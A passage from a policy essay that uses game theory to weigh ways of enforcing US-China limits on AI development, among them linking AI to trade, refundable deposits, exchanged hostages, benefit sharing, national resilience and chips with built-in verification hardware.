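AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues described, and argues that the right stabilising measures could turn threats of sabotage into a system of deterrence. Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He sees no obvious threshold at which to attack and doubts that intelligence would be reliable enough to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the attack. Each side, he writes, would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and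 a misreading could start a war.

### Linking AI to trade, chips and minerals

A country that cheats on AI restraint can also lose something outside AI. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies firms that compete in several markets and can answer a price cut in one with price cuts in all of them.

Suppose a state gains 5 by breaking an AI agreement, then loses 2 a round in the resulting race. It will keep the agreement only if its δ is at least 0.71. If it gains only 1 by breaking a trade agreement and then loses 3 a round, it will keep that agreement with a δ as low as 0.25. Now suppose the two are linked, so that a breach of either ends both. A state that breaks both gains 6 and then loses 5 a round, so it will keep them if its δ is at least 0.55. A state with a δ of 0.6 would therefore break the AI agreement if it stood alone, but keep it if it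 were linked to trade.

The link helps because the threatened punishment is greater than the trade agreement needs, and the excess can deter cheating on AI. Bernheim and Whinston found that linkage adds nothing between identical firms in identical markets. A firm that expects punishment in every market will cheat in all of them, so linking two identical markets doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment. Linking the usual AI game to a copy of itself would therefore still require a δ of 0.5.

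Agreements can also differ in how quickly a breach can be answered. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example in which collusion requires a δ of 0.5 in one market and 0.71 in another where each round lasts twice as long. Linking the markets lowers the δ needed to sustain collusion in both from 0.71 to 0.62. Trade penalties that take effect quickly could similarly support AI limits whose breaches take longer to answer.

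Linking agreements can help even when they are identical, if losing both hurts more than the sum of losing each. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, by economist Giancarlo Spagnolo, shows that linked agreements may then hold even if none could hold alone. A government might well find a trade war and an AI race together more than twice as bad as either alone.

The first of two main objections is that linkage may only shift enforcement from one issue to the other. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) models countries that bargain over tariffs and environmental taxes. If the two issues are unrelated and tariffs are easier to enforce, linking them leads to stricter environmental rules but higher tariffs. Linkage improves cooperation on both only if the issues interact, so that a country gains less by cheating on both at once than the sum of what it would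 gain by cheating on each alone. Limão also cites an experiment by Phillips and Mason in which linking two markets raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other.

The other objection is that a false alarm does more damage when agreements are linked. Suppose each of two agreements has a 25% chance of an accident that looks like a breach. The chance of losing both is 6% if they are separate, but 44% if an apparent breach of either ends both. Thomas also found that linking a market in which firms can see everything to one in which they cannot may bring no benefit. AI and trade would be such a pair, since tariffs are public and training runs may be secret.

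Governments sometimes retaliate across issues. According to Limão, the World Trade Organization allowed Ecuador to ignore its intellectual-property obligations to the European Union in a dispute over bananas.

The 2026 trade truce shows how much the United States and China could lose outside AI, and how unstable that cooperation is. On 23 September Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended from 10 November to 10 January 2027, even though China had fallen short on a pledge to buy American farm products other than soybeans (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On 9 November China extended its pause on rare-earth export curbs (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). A week later Washington issued its new chip rule. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), China's Commerce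 Ministry threatened countermeasures, and a separate suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse later that month.

Both governments tolerated some friction to preserve the truce, but China's control over minerals did not prevent the chip rule. They also discussed AI separately from trade, so the truce has not tested whether trade can enforce limits on AI. The truce may also be too fragile to enforce them. In the example above, a state with a δ of 0.6 keeps the linked agreement only if the chance of the trade part collapsing for unrelated reasons is below about 17% per round. Both sides renew the truce only two months at a time, so it is hard to be confident that the risk is that low.

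Chip sales are more closely related to AI limits than soybean sales are. China would be a safer customer for chips if it accepted a verified cap on its computing power, so a chip deal and an AI deal could be worth more together. But China would keep the chips it had imported even if it broke the AI deal. Rented computing in American data centres would be a better incentive to comply, because Washington could cut it off.

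### Refundable deposits

Trade does not help in the last round if it is about to end too. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stake that does not depend on future dealings. After each round, the players see what everyone did and may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. When the game ends, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player who deviated. After any deviation, the players stop paying and race until the end.

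The table applies this to a game that both states know will last three rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.9. Each state gets back its total deposit of 2 at the end. The last two columns give the value of all payoffs from that round onwards, net of deposits.

| Round | Deposit paid after the round | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
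| 2 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | none | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Without deposits, both states would cheat in round three and cooperation would unravel. The deposits ensure that neither gains by cheating at any point, and a slightly larger deposit would make compliance strictly better than cheating. Each state's only cost is the delay in getting its money back, which is worth about 0.2 today.

Two rounds are too few with these payoffs, because a state could cheat in the first round before depositing anything. Two rounds are enough if the payoff for mutual restraint is 4 instead of 3. Salizzoni and colleagues found that two or three rounds suffice for most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas they took from earlier research.

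In a longer game the payments can be small. If δ is 0.9, paying 0.1 a round costs at most 1 in present value, however long the game lasts, but after 20 rounds the state has 2 at stake.

Deposits solve the problem of a known last round, but not the problem of impatience. However many rounds are played, the scheme fails if δ is below 0.5, the critical value for grim trigger in this case, and it needs more rounds as δ falls toward that value. Under earlier proposals, mostly for environmental treaties, members would deposit the whole stake before the first round. This ties up the money for longer but also protects the first round.

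The final stake must also be at least T − R, the gain from cheating in the last round, however patient the players are and however long the game lasts. That minimum is 2 with the usual payoffs but 17 if the payoff for racing alone is 20. It triples if inspectors would catch only one breach in three, because a cheat would usually get its stake back. The model itself assumes that everyone sees every action, and Salizzoni and colleagues leave imperfect monitoring to later work.

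### Who could hold a superpower's deposit?

The intermediary has to see what the players do, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". They suggest governments could deposit sovereign bonds, but a country's own bonds would be a poor choice because it could refuse to pay the holder after a breach. Gold or other countries' bonds would be better.

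Finding a third party to hold the deposits is harder. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so a large power can lose access to money it keeps abroad. But those governments acted together, with American support. A Swiss or Singaporean bank that withheld a deposit from the United States would risk American sanctions, and one that withheld a deposit from China might lose its Chinese business. A holder that feared both countries might return the money to both, whatever they had done.

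The two countries could do without a neutral holder by exchanging hostages, meaning assets that each places within the other's reach. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada would serve this purpose. China already holds a large amount of US government debt, which Washington could freeze, and American companies own factories in China.

The danger of a hostage is that the country holding it may seize it even though the other country has kept the agreement. In a 1983 article on hostages in business contracts, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that the best hostage is one its owner values highly but the holder does not. A chip that needs the other country's permission to keep working comes close, because disabling it hurts the owner without giving the other country a chip to use.

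### Making defeat survivable

Governments may race because they fear defeat more than they want victory. Sharing the benefits of AI would make winning less valuable and losing less harmful. In the RAND example, the winner was 100 better off than the loser, and a country that accelerated alone gained 20 from better odds of winning but lost 10 from added danger. If the winner had to give the loser more than 25, the gap between them would fall below 50, and the better odds would be worth less than the 10 lost to added danger. Neither country would then want to accelerate first.

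The main objection to promises to share the benefits of AI is that a winner with a decisive advantage could keep everything. Sharing some benefits before either country wins is more credible than promising to share them afterward. Each country could, for example, own shares in the other's AI companies or keep copies of jointly developed models on its own territory.

Secure nuclear forces protect the loser of an AI race without any promise from the winner. IAPS argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed. Secure forces also let a government wait before reacting to a suspected breach, because its survival does not depend on acting first.

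Mazarr proposes a broader strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect its data centres, infrastructure and society well enough that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Mazarr thinks this is closer to what kept the Cold War stable, which was each side's ability to strike back after an attack rather than a standing threat to strike first.

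The "mutual restraint" in his proposal is restraint in attacking and dominating others. He does not propose limiting AI development, and he even calls for more investment. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy does not restrict the pace of progress either. It calls for resilience and new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

Both strategies could still support an agreement on limits, because a government that can survive being cheated needs less trust in its rival. In the earlier example, being restrained alone had a payoff of −10. If resilience raised that payoff to −3, the confidence a government needs in its rival would fall from 73% to 50%. But resilience may also make a mutual race more bearable, which weakens the punishment for cheating. If P rose from 1 to 2, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

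### Hardware limits that slow a breakout

Aarne and Petrie propose chips with built-in processors that can verify or block their use. These chips could make a breach slower and less likely to succeed. The United States and China would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the chips, so every chip could carry two of these processors, one from each country, and lock if their results differed. Alternatively, each country could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips.

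A cheat could still corrupt the factory, tamper with chips in a secret data centre or make chips without the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a more than 99% chance for a batch of 5,000. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a finished model, and the test would probably miss it. Hardware limits are therefore better at stopping a large secret training run than at containing a dangerous model.

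The added time can make a breakout much more likely to be discovered. Suppose inspectors discover a breakout once every 12 months on average. A six-month breakout then has a 61% chance of escaping discovery, while a 24-month breakout has a 14% chance. In the earlier example with a prize worth 100 and a δ of 0.9, a state complied if its chance of winning outright was below 19%, so having to spend 24 months on a breakout would be enough to deter it.

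The main weakness is that existing chips lack these processors, so a country could use its stockpile of older chips for a breakout unless inspectors found and registered them. Aarne and Petrie also assume that states will retaliate once they detect tampering, so the hardware only gives them time to respond.

### If a decisive advantage is real

A larger prize changes which measures are worth having. The next table shows the highest chance of outright victory at which a state with a δ of 0.9 still complies. It assumes that a failed breach leads to a permanent race and the loss of the added stake, and that a winner keeps its trade and recovers its deposit.

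| Added stake | Victory worth 10 a round | Victory worth 100 a round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 1.6% |
| Trade worth 3 a round | 38% | 4.2% |
| Deposit worth 20 | 34% | 3.6% |

With the smaller prize, trade or a deposit makes an agreement much more robust. With the larger one, neither deters a breach that has a 5% chance of winning, even though the deposit is ten times the usual temptation. If inspectors take a year on average to discover a breakout, the breakout would have to last about 50 months for its chance of success to fall to 1.6%. The trade link would shorten the required time to 38 months, which is still a very long time in AI.

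If a decisive advantage is possible, hardware limits and fast detection are the most useful measures, because they lower the chance that a country can win by breaching the agreement. Prepared responses help only if they take effect before the breakout succeeds, and a promise to share the benefits afterwards helps little.

If neither side can gain a decisive advantage, the victim of a breach can always punish it later. Trade links and deposits then work as their models predict, and frequent reviews shorten the time a cheater can profit.

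Secure nuclear forces and resilience are different because they help determine whether an advantage is decisive. A country that can still retaliate and keep its infrastructure running has not lost for good, so its rival has less to gain by cheating. Mazarr relies on these protections working, since he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the other. He concedes that one profound threshold could change this, and that leaders might also act dangerously if they merely believed in such a threshold.
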